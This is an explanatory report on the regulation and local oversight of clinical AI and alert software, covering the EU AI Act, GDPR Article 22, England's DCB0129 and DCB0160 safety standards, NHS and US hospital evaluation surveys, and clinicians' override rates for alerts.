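*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) sets out two ways a monitoring tool can become high-risk. One is through product law, chiefly the EU's Medical Device Regulation, and the other is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act.

Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in all three classes must be assessed by an independent body before sale, and Shojaei and colleagues note that this requirement automatically makes an AI device high-risk. A sepsis alert would be in Class IIa at least, and probably higher, because a missed case can be fatal.

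Annex III covers systems that assess emergency calls, set priorities for sending ambulances or triage emergency patients. Software that ranks people arriving at an emergency department by urgency is therefore high-risk even if it is not a medical device. Listed systems that do not materially influence decisions are exempt unless they profile individuals, and scoring a person's health will usually count as profiling. A deterioration alert on an ordinary ward is not emergency triage, so it is high-risk only if it qualifies as a medical device.

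The two routes also give patients different protections. Before using a system on the list, a public hospital must assess its effect on fundamental rights, and a patient significantly affected by a decision based on that system's output can ask for an explanation. Neither rule applies to a tool that is high-risk only because it is a device.

Khan and Saeed compare two hospital programs. One reorders a doctor's worklist according to which patients' studies suggest disease, and it may well be a regulated device because it uses data about individuals and foreseeably affects their care. The other is a dashboard that shows how many patients a department has handled, and it is not a regulated device. By the same reasoning, COMPOSER would be a device, but a program that counts infections across a hospital would not. Software that sorts incident reports for a safety team would not normally be a device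 either, since it has no medical purpose for the patient in the report.

The test depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares. Khan and Saeed object that a company could describe its software as merely advisory while knowing that clinicians will follow it. They prefer a reading that also considers the software's foreseeable influence on clinicians. The point is unsettled, and manufacturers can reply that this reading would make classification harder to predict.

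The FDA generally exempts drug-interaction software, but EU law can treat it as a medical device. In a 2017 case brought by the French trade body SNITEM and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's own data to detect interactions and excessive doses can meet the definition. A doctor's ability to check the warning, on which the FDA's exemption depends, does not exclude the software from the EU definition.

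The AI Act applies to a device only if it is also an AI system. The Act's definition resembles California's, so it probably excludes NEWS2 and the simplest drug checkers too. However, the July 2026 amendments to the Act list "expert systems" among AI technologies, so the Act could cover a drug checker that reasons from encoded medical knowledge.

The law may also have a gap for software that hospitals build for themselves. The Medical Device Regulation exempts hospitals from most of its requirements for devices they make and use in-house, if they meet certain conditions. If such a device needs no independent assessment, it arguably does not become high-risk through the device route, even when a commercial product that does the same job is high-risk.

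### When the duties begin

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, such as emergency triage software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices. Guides written before July 2026, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, give August 2026 as the deadline.

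Tools on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so many may never have to. A tool counts as on the market by then if the company had already sold that type and model in the EU, even if a particular hospital buys it later. If a company first sells a sepsis tool in 2027 and never changes it significantly, a private hospital could buy it in 2029 without taking on any duty under Article 26.

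Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended article does not settle whether a publicly run hospital counts as a public authority, which matters a great deal in countries where the state owns most hospitals.

Retraining a tool could end its exemption. Khan and Saeed argue that retraining is a "substantial modification" under a related rule if it changes the tool's documented clinical performance, and that it should then require a new assessment. If regulators also treat such retraining as a significant design change, companies that update their software as patients and treatments change will take on duties that companies with ageing models avoid. This would give companies a reason to delay updates that patients need.

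Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty to act on AI literacy, meaning their staff's understanding of the AI they use. The July 2026 amendments softened this duty. Hospitals must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### How medical-device reform could change this

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that could mean much of the AI Act no longer applies in hospitals. The proposal would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's high-risk duties apply to Section A products alongside the legislation that already covers them, but only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, and these do not include Article 14 or Article 26.

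The July 2026 amendments moved only machinery to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the 2028 date still applies to them unless lawmakers adopt the separate revision.

The treatment of machinery shows what such a move could mean. The Commission must write AI requirements into the machinery rules that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The listed provisions do not include Article 26. If medical devices were treated the same way, manufacturers would still have to build in the means to intervene, but hospitals might no longer have to appoint people with the competence and authority to use them. Both duties would probably still apply to emergency triage tools, because Annex III also lists them.

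However, the amended AI Act also allows the Commission to limit certain requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will do so. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The Commission would find it hard to justify dropping Article 14 for medical devices on this ground, since Shojaei and colleagues found that the Medical Device Regulation only partly matches the AI Act's oversight rules.

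### Decisions made by software alone

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to hospitals. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even these decisions can use health data only if the person explicitly consents or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it, and only with suitable safeguards.

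A typical sepsis alert does not fall under Article 22, because a nurse reads it, looks at the patient and decides whether to call a doctor. The prostate tool's confident negatives are much closer to a solely automated decision, as is software that removes patients from an urgent list without anyone looking at them. Khan and Saeed include Article 22 among the checks for a triage tool that patients use directly.

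In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities took the view that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article, so having someone at the hospital sign may not be enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's results without influencing them does not count.

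Article 22 is therefore stricter than AB 1979 about the doctor who accepts suggestions for 40 patients with one click. Whether the decisions are solely automated depends on how they were actually made, so it is not enough that the doctor could have disagreed. If the suggestions significantly affect the patients, for example by sending some of them home, the decisions may be solely automated despite the doctor's signature.

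The Court of Justice extended the article's scope in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, if a hospital almost always withholds a bed from patients below a certain risk score, calculating that score might itself be an automated decision. But the court has not ruled on a clinical score, and a doctor who examines the patient has far more independent evidence than a bank clerk reading a credit file.

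Article 22 therefore gives a hospital a strong reason to have someone properly review certain outputs. But like Colorado's appeal right, it does little for patients the system fails to flag.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act relaxes the rules for many automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on those that use health data. It also puts into statute the point that a routine signature is not meaningful involvement, for which the EU relies on guidelines.

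### England's clinical safety standards

The AI Act does not apply to hospitals in England. Their main obligations come from two standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, which the NHS issues under section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. That section allows the government and NHS England to set information standards for health and care. NHS bodies originally had only to "have regard to" a standard, but the Health and Care Act 2022 provided for a duty to comply. NHS England treats both standards as mandatory.

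DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, and work through similar steps:

1. It identifies hazards, meaning the ways in which the software could contribute to harm. For a sepsis tool, these might include an alert that arrives too late, appears on the wrong patient's chart or never appears.
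2. It estimates how severe and how likely each harm is, and records this in a hazard log.
3. It chooses controls to reduce the risks, such as a change to the software, staff training or a backup procedure, and checks that they work.
4. It writes a clinical safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that the software is safe enough to use. The clinical safety officer must approve it.

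The manufacturer completes these steps before releasing the product and gives its safety case to the hospital. The hospital then makes its own assessment, because many hazards depend on local conditions. A manufacturer may know how often its model misses sepsis but not how many nurses work on a ward at night or how long the hospital plans to mute repeat alerts. After launch, the hospital must watch for safety incidents and update its assessment when the software or its use changes significantly.

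This is mandatory human review of the system as a whole. A clinical safety officer can approve a sepsis alert system without seeing any patient's score, and the standards do not require a nurse to examine the alerts it produces. A hospital can add case-by-case review as a control, for instance by requiring a doctor to see each flagged patient before starting antibiotics. It would then need to show that the control works, and having too few doctors on the ward would itself be a hazard.

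The standards do not set a minimum sensitivity or require a local evaluation of the tool's accuracy. A hospital could write a careful safety case that relied on the manufacturer's figures from another population. A diligent clinical safety officer would treat that reliance as a hazard, because the Epic score's thresholds varied so much between American hospitals, but the quality of the assessment depends on the officer's judgement and time.

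The English standards are broader than the Californian and EU laws in that they cover health software whether or not it uses AI. An electronic NEWS2 chart therefore needs a safety case, just as a machine-learning score does. But the standards are aimed at software that supports patients' care, so they probably do not cover a program that only sorts old incident reports.

Their main weakness is enforcement. Manufacturers and hospitals keep their own hazard logs and safety cases. No national body has to approve a safety case before a tool goes live, and none routinely checks that one exists. NHS buyers can request a manufacturer's documents through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a checklist for buying software, but those documents do not show whether the hospital has done its own assessment. Researchers have had to use freedom-of-information requests to find out how many hospitals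 comply.

The safety check that must follow every MOSS signal goes further than the standards because it requires a person to respond to each output. But the requirement comes from NHS operational policy and concerns a whole maternity unit, which receives far fewer signals than a ward receives alerts.

### Reform in England

NHS England has been reviewing DCB0129 and DCB0160, whose current versions date from 2018 and apply to software much as they do to any other health IT product. An AI tool can become less accurate as patients or treatments change, even if nobody alters the software, so a safety case written at launch may become out of date without an obvious prompt for the hospital to revise it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 separately provides for information standards to bind IT suppliers directly and creates powers to enforce them.

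British medical device law still follows older EU rules, which put much decision-support software in the lowest risk class and let manufacturers certify it without an independent assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has proposed moving more of this software into higher classes. In September 2025 it also set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new regulatory framework.

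Higher device classes would bring more independent scrutiny before a tool reaches a hospital, but they would not add a duty to review alerts at the bedside, since device law mainly binds the manufacturer. A change to DCB0160 would affect hospitals more directly because it could require local accuracy tests, regular rechecks or a named person to monitor the tool after launch.

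## Do hospitals check the tools they use?

Many hospitals either do not check their software or cannot show that they have. In England, where the law requires a safety assessment, NHS organisations had no documented assessment for about 70% of the health software they reported on in 2025. In the United States, where most such checks are voluntary, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive tools in 2024 had tested at least a few for accuracy on local patients, but a smaller share had tested most of their tools.

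These figures measure system-level oversight, not how often a nurse or doctor examined an alert.

### What NHS organisations could document

No national body lists the software used across the NHS or the products that have met the two clinical safety standards. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) reports the first national figures, which came from freedom-of-information requests. Public bodies must answer these requests unless an exemption applies.

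In February and March 2025 they wrote to 239 organisations: 187 trusts that run hospitals, mental health or community services, 10 ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan local services. They asked how many health software products each organisation used, and how many of those had a safety case report from the manufacturer (DCB0129), from the organisation itself (DCB0160), or from both.

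By June, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them said how many products they used, for a total of 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in use at one organisation, so a product that ten trusts use counts ten times. Counting each use separately is appropriate because each trust must make its own DCB0160 assessment.

Some organisations could count their software products but could not say which ones had safety documents, so the results on assurance are based on fewer deployments.

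| Safety case reports held | Share of deployments | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 1,612 of 9,292 |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 746 of 8,560 |
| Organisation's own only | 4.6% | 415 of 9,014 |
| Neither | 70.1% | 5,982 of 8,536 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different numbers of organisations answered each question. Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* repeated the study's headline figure of more than 10,000 products without assurance. Oskrochi and colleagues estimated that number by applying the 70% to all 14,747 deployments, whereas the organisations reported 5,982.

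At the median organisation, 25.6% of products had both reports. The figure for all deployments together was lower, at 17.3%, because organisations with a lot of software count for more in it and tended to have lower rates. A quarter of organisations had both reports for fewer than 8% of their products, and another quarter had them for more than 55%.

Thirteen organisations reported having both documents for every product they used, and sixteen reported that none of their products had full assurance. Oskrochi and colleagues take the thirteen as evidence that full compliance is achievable, but eight of them were integrated care boards, and the median board used only three products. The largest fully compliant organisation used 50, about as many as the median hospital trust, so an ordinary trust could meet the standards. It is less certain that a trust with several hundred products could do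 the same.

### What a missing safety case means

The standards cover all health software, and the study did not count AI separately. The 70% figure can include clerical systems as well as deterioration scores, so it cannot be used to work out how many sepsis alerts lack a safety case. AI tools may have better paperwork than the average product because they are newer. For example, one organisation said it started its clinical safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades.

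Organisations also disagreed about what to count. Three trusts reported only three products each, while another organisation reported 1,115. One said that only its "five core" patient-record systems fell under the standards. The standards define health software broadly, but later NHS guidance limits them to products that influence direct care in real or near-real time. Oskrochi and colleagues think narrow counting hides more products without assurance. This is plausible, because a trust that forgets a product is unlikely to have written a safety case for it.

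A missing document does not prove that nobody assessed the risk, because a clinical safety officer may have done so and stored the report where the person answering the request could not find it. Oskrochi and colleagues sometimes claim more than their data support on this point, saying that no risk assessment had taken place for products without documents. A lost report is still a problem, because the hospital cannot update it if the supplier changes the software.

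Having a document also does not prove that the assessment was good. The study did not examine the quality of any safety case, and its authors acknowledge that some are lightly edited templates or copies of another organisation's work. Two of the four authors also sell clinical safety services, so they could profit if the NHS buys more of these services. This is more of a concern for their recommendations than for the counts, which the NHS organisations supplied.

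Much of the gap may come from old software. In 2024 a council of clinical safety officers argued that systems that have run for many years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with cases in which faults went unnoticed for years. The case closest to AI-assisted monitoring involves QRISK2, a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of heart attack and stroke. From 2009 to 2016, an error in one supplier's version gave some patients the wrong risk estimate, and it affected at least 260,000 people.

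Doctors saw those scores one patient at a time, and a wrong score can look just like a right one. The incident is good evidence that long use does not make software safe, but it does not show that a safety case would have caught the error. That would have depended on whether anyone thought to test how the software read its diagnostic codes.

### Why the documents are missing

In reply to the requests, one organisation said it did not ask suppliers for their DCB0129 documents when buying software, because suppliers should provide them anyway, and it did not record whether they had. Another said it reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or when they were being developed further. Grimes and Oskrochi, who co-wrote the study, report in *The NHS's digital blind spot* (2025) that, in their clinical and commercial experience, many clinicians do not know the law applies to the digital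 tools they adopt.

A follow-up, *Unfit for the future?*, published in BMJ Innovations in August 2026, analysed these written comments together with unpublished staffing data. According to a BMJ Group press release, it found four causes that reinforce one another: staff understood the standards poorly, organisations had weak governance, their procedures for assessing software did not work well, and they treated the clinical safety officer role as an extra task for someone with another job.

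The 163 organisations that gave staffing data had, on average, the equivalent of about one full-time clinical safety officer each. Trusts averaged 1.3 and integrated care boards 0.4. The written comments suggested that these figures were too high, because most officers did the work alongside other duties. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time their officers spent on it. In eleven, the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse or an associate medical director, who had authority but little time for the work.

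By a rough calculation, this leaves officers little time for each product. The first study found an average of 107 products per hospital trust, so 1.3 officers would have about 82 each. An officer who works 1,650 hours a year could spend about 20 hours on each product, and in that time would have to complete or update the whole safety assessment and investigate any incidents. That may be plenty for a stable booking system, but an officer needs to review a sepsis model again whenever its threshold, users or patients change.

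Training for clinical safety officers is also short. The usual course takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, according to Oskrochi and colleagues, and it need not cover how to test a predictive model. Ben Jeeves, who chairs the council of safety officers, told Digital Health News that the gap would remain unless the number of officers grew with the amount of technology.

The hours alone do not prove that staffing causes the gap. An organisation that cares little about the standards may appoint few safety officers and write few safety cases, and extra posts there would help only if managers also changed their priorities. To address both staffing and priorities, the follow-up recommends that the Care Quality Commission enforce the standards, that NHS England include compliance in its framework for judging NHS organisations, and that safety officers have a formal career path with levels of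 competence.

The follow-up also recommends that organisations share what they learn about common hazards, which could save much repeated work. A trust adopting a deterioration score could start from another trust's hazard log and spend its own officer's time on local hazards.

### How many American hospitals test their tools

The main American evidence comes from a yearly technology survey by the American Hospital Association, the national hospital trade body. The survey is addressed to whoever knows most about information technology at each hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), written for the federal health department, analyses two years of replies. About half of hospitals answered in 2024, and the analysts weighted the results to represent the rest.

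In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record software, up from 66% in 2023. The survey behind these figures counted older statistical models as predictive AI, as well as machine learning. By far the most common clinical uses were predicting risks for inpatients, such as sepsis or a fall, and identifying outpatients who might need follow-up. About nine in ten hospitals with predictive AI used it to predict inpatient risks.

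Hospitals then reported what share of these models they had evaluated with data from their own patients or health system, choosing from all, most, some, few, none or "don't know". Two sets of figures based on these answers seem to conflict. In their summary, Chang and colleagues report that 82% of hospitals evaluated their tools for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% after launch. For the same year, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report 70.7%, 56.9% and 58.1% in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*.

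The figures differ because the higher ones include every hospital that had evaluated any of its models, even a few, while Huang and colleagues counted only those that had evaluated all or most of them. Chang and colleagues report almost identical figures for that group. A third analysis, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), gives even lower figures. It included hospitals whose models ran outside the patient record, and those hospitals probably have less capacity to test them.

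| Local evaluation in 2024 | Any models (Chang) | All or most (Chang) | All or most (Huang) | All or most (Everson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| After launch | 79% | 58% | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The lower figures are more informative for a patient. A hospital with ten models would count towards the 82% even if it had tested only the one that predicts missed appointments and not its sepsis alert. A hospital that had tested most of its models might also have left out the sepsis alert.

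Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested at least a few models for accuracy rose only from 80% to 82%. The share that had tested all or most of their models rose more, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Hospitals that already did some testing seem to have extended it to more of their models.

Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three checks each hospital did for most or all of its models. Almost half (46.7%) did all three, and about a third (32.6%) did none. Relatively few did one or two, which suggests that hospitals tend to have either a working evaluation programme or none.

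Hospitals could mean very different things by "evaluated". The survey did not ask how many patients a test included, when it took place, or what the hospital did if the tool performed badly. A hospital that found its sepsis model caught only 41% of cases and kept using it unchanged could give the same answer as one that changed the threshold or switched the model off. A hospital could also rely on a test from elsewhere in its health system, where the patients may be different.

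In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital checked its tools for accuracy, 18% whether it monitored them after launch and 21% whether it checked them for bias. The survey was meant for the person best informed about the hospital's technology, so these replies suggest that some evaluation happens without that person's knowledge, or that nobody keeps track of it.

About three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Two-thirds named a dedicated committee or task force, and 60% named department heads. Chang and colleagues compare this with banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each check financial models. The comparison holds only if each group has its own task. The English rules require one clinician to approve the safety case, but the American survey does not show who, if anyone, could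 stop a hospital from using a tool.

### Large systems and independent hospitals

Chang and colleagues found wide differences between types of hospital. The three right-hand columns of the table below cover only hospitals that used predictive AI. The figures in these columns fit the lower set of national figures, so they appear to count hospitals that had checked all or most of their models.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Used predictive AI | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
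|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Whether a hospital belongs to a system makes more difference than its size. Small hospitals were 9 percentage points less likely than large ones to test most of their models for accuracy, but independent hospitals were 35 points less likely than system members. A small hospital in a system can use the system's analysts, while an independent hospital has to find its own. Consistent with this, 55% of system members used models they had developed themselves, compared with 23% of independent hospitals.

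The gap in accuracy testing also grew. In 2023, 66% of system members and 44% of independent hospitals tested most of their models. In 2024, the figures were 76% and 41%.

The choice of software vendor may be part of the explanation. Among customers of the leading vendor of patient-record software, 80% tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of other vendors' customers. The table does not separate the vendor's effect from the effects of a hospital's wealth or membership in a hospital system, so it cannot show whether an independent hospital would test more if it changed its software.

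Independent hospitals are also less likely to use these tools, which limits how many patients the lack of testing affects. About 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI and did not report testing most of it (59% of the 37% that use it). The figure for system members is about 21%, so a rule requiring accuracy tests would affect a similar share of each group, but independent hospitals would have less help complying.

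### The 2025 survey

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports the next survey, which ran from April to October 2025. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which produces text such as draft clinical notes, more than double the share in 2024. About 69% used predictive AI, and 70% said they used AI to predict inpatients' risks.

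Only 57% of hospitals reported predictive AI built into the patient record, compared with 71% a year earlier. This difference does not necessarily mean that hospitals gave up their tools. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, which lowers the percentage.

The 2025 analysis covers which tools hospitals used and who supplied them. It does not measure local evaluation, so it cannot show whether the improvement between 2023 and 2024 continued. The work of evaluation has grown, since hospitals that used AI reported an average of nine of the sixteen uses on the survey's list. A committee that once had to test a few risk scores may now also have to examine software that summarises patients' charts for the next nurse on duty.

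### Legal duties and good practice

An English trust breaches a legal duty if it has no safety case for a product covered by the standards. The breach rarely has consequences because no one routinely checks for it, but if a patient is harmed, Oskrochi and colleagues expect that the patient's lawyers could use the missing safety case to argue that the trust had been reckless.

An American hospital usually breaks no equivalent rule if it has never measured the sensitivity of its sepsis alert. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes federal oversight as split between several agencies, none of which is responsible for a tool throughout its life. The accuracy figures therefore mostly show whether hospitals follow good practice.

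The federal rule under Section 1557 makes bias a partial exception, but it does not require a statistical test on local patients. Hospitals also had until May 2025 to comply with the part on decision-support tools, and the 2024 survey closed before then. The 43% that did not report testing most of their models for bias were therefore not necessarily breaking the law.

The figures of 17% in England and 71% in the United States measure different things, so they do not show that American hospitals are four times as careful. The English figure is based on whether two documents exist for each piece of health software, and the American one on hospitals' own reports of whether they have tested most of a much smaller group of tools. An NHS trust could hold both documents without having measured a tool's accuracy on its own patients, while an American hospital that measures accuracy every month might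 never have written down what would happen if the alerts stopped working overnight.

### Voluntary guidance and its cost

The most prominent American attempt to set a common standard is the guidance on responsible use of AI that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published in September 2025. The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits most of the country's hospitals, and the coalition's members include health systems and technology companies. Under the guidance, hospitals should set up formal governance of their AI tools, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and train staff. The guidance also covers risk and bias assessment, ongoing quality checks, and confidential reporting of safety incidents.

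The guidance on checking tools is more specific than American law. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask before buying a tool how the vendor tested it and whether those tests reflect the hospital's own patients. After launch, the hospital should keep monitoring the tool, and more closely if it directly affects care. A sepsis alert, for example, would need closer attention than software that predicts missed appointments.

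The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification the two organisations said they would develop from it. A hospital can ignore both without losing its accreditation. The guidance could still carry some legal weight, because a patient's lawyer might cite it as evidence of what a careful hospital does. Certification could give hospitals a reason to keep records they now lack, though the hospitals most likely to apply are those that already have a committee and analysts.

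Cost is the main obstacle for the others. Healthcare Dive points to the labour needed to govern these tools and watch for declining performance. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends that hospitals set up multidisciplinary oversight early, and warns that rural and independent hospitals that fall behind in technology can also fall behind in care. If testing is expensive, a small hospital may go without a useful tool or use it untested.

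Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure a tool's accuracy precisely, a problem that money alone does not solve. Suppose a rural hospital has 3,000 emergency visits a year and sepsis occurs in 2.9% of them, the rate that Dutta and colleagues found at Mass General Brigham. The hospital would have 87 septic patients a year to test its alert on. If the alert flagged 52 of them, the measured sensitivity would be 60%, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%. If a group made up a tenth of those patients, the hospital would have about nine cases with which to test for bias against that group.

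Hospitals in a large system can pool their patient data to get a clearer answer. An independent hospital would have to combine its data with data from other hospitals that use the same tool at the same threshold, or collect cases for several years, during which the vendor might replace the model.

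## What do nurses and doctors do with the alerts?

Doctors and nurses dismiss most of the drug and deterioration alerts they receive, often within seconds. Many alerts are wrong or tell clinicians something they already know, so dismissing them does not prove carelessness. Hospital logs record clicks but not the reasoning behind them, so they rarely show whether anyone reviewed the alert. Some nurses say their employers make it hard to disagree with the software, but the employers dispute this.

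### How often clinicians override alerts

Doctors mostly encounter alerts when they prescribe. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports that in older studies, override rates for drug-interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. Nurses at Duke ignored a similar share of deterioration alerts, 86%.

A single rate can hide large differences between alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on software that checks prescriptions at a specialist hospital and raises alerts at three levels.

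| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescription intercepted | Prescription not intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

About two-thirds of the alerts failed to stop the prescription, but the rate at each of the three levels was far from that average. The hospital had also downgraded some kinds of alerts to reminders, such as those for prescribing a drug for an unsuitable condition, and these prescriptions were more likely to go through. The override rate therefore depends partly on how forcefully a hospital presents an alert.

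Override rates also vary for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein and warn staff about unusual doses. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found very different override rates at institutions whose staff used the pumps' built-in dose limits about equally often. The paper suggests that the institutions may have configured the limits differently.

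Repeat alerts can also inflate the override rate. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where software raised 895 sepsis alerts for 406 patients over three months, and 54% of them were repeats. If a nurse examines a child, rules out sepsis and dismisses the alert and three repeats, the log may record four overrides for one judgement.

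### Sound judgement, inattention or a poor tool

The review of shared decision support describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. At such a hospital, the override rate alone would not show whether doctors read the alerts. Suppose two doctors each receive 100 alerts, eight of which matter, and each overrides 92. The first reads them all and acts on the eight that matter. The second reads none and accepts eight at random, so she overrides about seven of the eight that matter.

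To tell these doctors apart, researchers have to go back to the patients' records and judge whether each alert and the clinician's response to it were right for that patient. Overriding a correct alert is usually a mistake, unless the clinician dealt with the danger in another way. Accepting a wrong alert is also a mistake, but it counts as a success in a simple override rate. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which treats overrides as information about how well a tool works, cites a framework for assessing both alerts and responses.

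Even a study of this kind can mislead if it reports only the share of overrides that were appropriate. When 99% of alerts are wrong, a clinician who dismisses them all unread makes the right choice 99% of the time. The share of correct alerts that clinicians override is more informative, because it shows how often they dismiss a warning that could have helped.

Patterns in the logs can also be evidence that clinicians are using judgement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken this type of painkiller before, but about 4% for those who had not. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients who break the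 drugs down most slowly (30%) than for those less severely affected (39%).

The difference would not have been so large if clinicians had clicked through the alerts without reading them, so many were probably considering the patient's history. Some overrides could still be unsafe, since a patient who tolerated a short course of a painkiller could be harmed by a longer one.

Clinicians who override an alert sometimes intend to act on it later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analysed a primary-care alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%), and in 650 of those they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are reasonable ways to review an alert, but the log records only what users intended to do, not whether they did it.

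Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* said they dismissed Epic's sepsis alert because they disagreed with it, were already investigating sepsis, were busy with urgent work or were not on the patient's main team. Dismissing the alert matters little if the doctor is already investigating sepsis, but a doctor who dismisses it during an emergency may miss a useful warning.

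Other overrides come from faults in the alert itself. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a patient's home medicines but can appear before the pharmacists have finished their part of the check. Another prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because the patient's general problem list includes a diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient came to hospital for something else. This alert also gives nurses no way to act on it directly.

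A poor tool can also make staff inattentive through alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of ward monitoring, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. In some, staff ignored alarms or deliberately turned them off.

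Redesigning an alert system can help. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and made the alert criteria more selective, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. Clinicians accepted the new version more readily.

### Response times and missing responses

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites figures from a large academic health system where pop-up alerts appeared 53,106 times a month in inpatient care. The alerts took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time a month, or just under five seconds per alert. That is long enough to read a short message and click, but not to look through a patient's chart.

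Five seconds may understate the attention an alert receives. The clinicians interviewed about Epic's sepsis alert complained that they had to leave the alert window to review the patient, so a log of time in that window would leave out the review. A nurse who has just come from the bedside may also need only a moment to recognise a false alarm.

Spending more time on an alert does not necessarily mean reviewing it more carefully either. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that completing a smoking-screening alert in cancer clinics took an average of 53 seconds per visit, while postponing it took 52. The alert fired an average of 2.7 times for each time someone completed it.

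Some warnings stay on the screen without interrupting anyone. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* reports that 11,428 medication alerts in hospital logs stayed on display for a median of three days. The display time does not show whether a doctor read an alert in the first minute or never noticed it.

The share of alerts that get no response ranges from about 6% of San Diego's sepsis alerts to most of Duke's deterioration alerts. Workload is a likely reason for the difference, since Duke's software raised far more alerts, but the tools also differed in accuracy and design.

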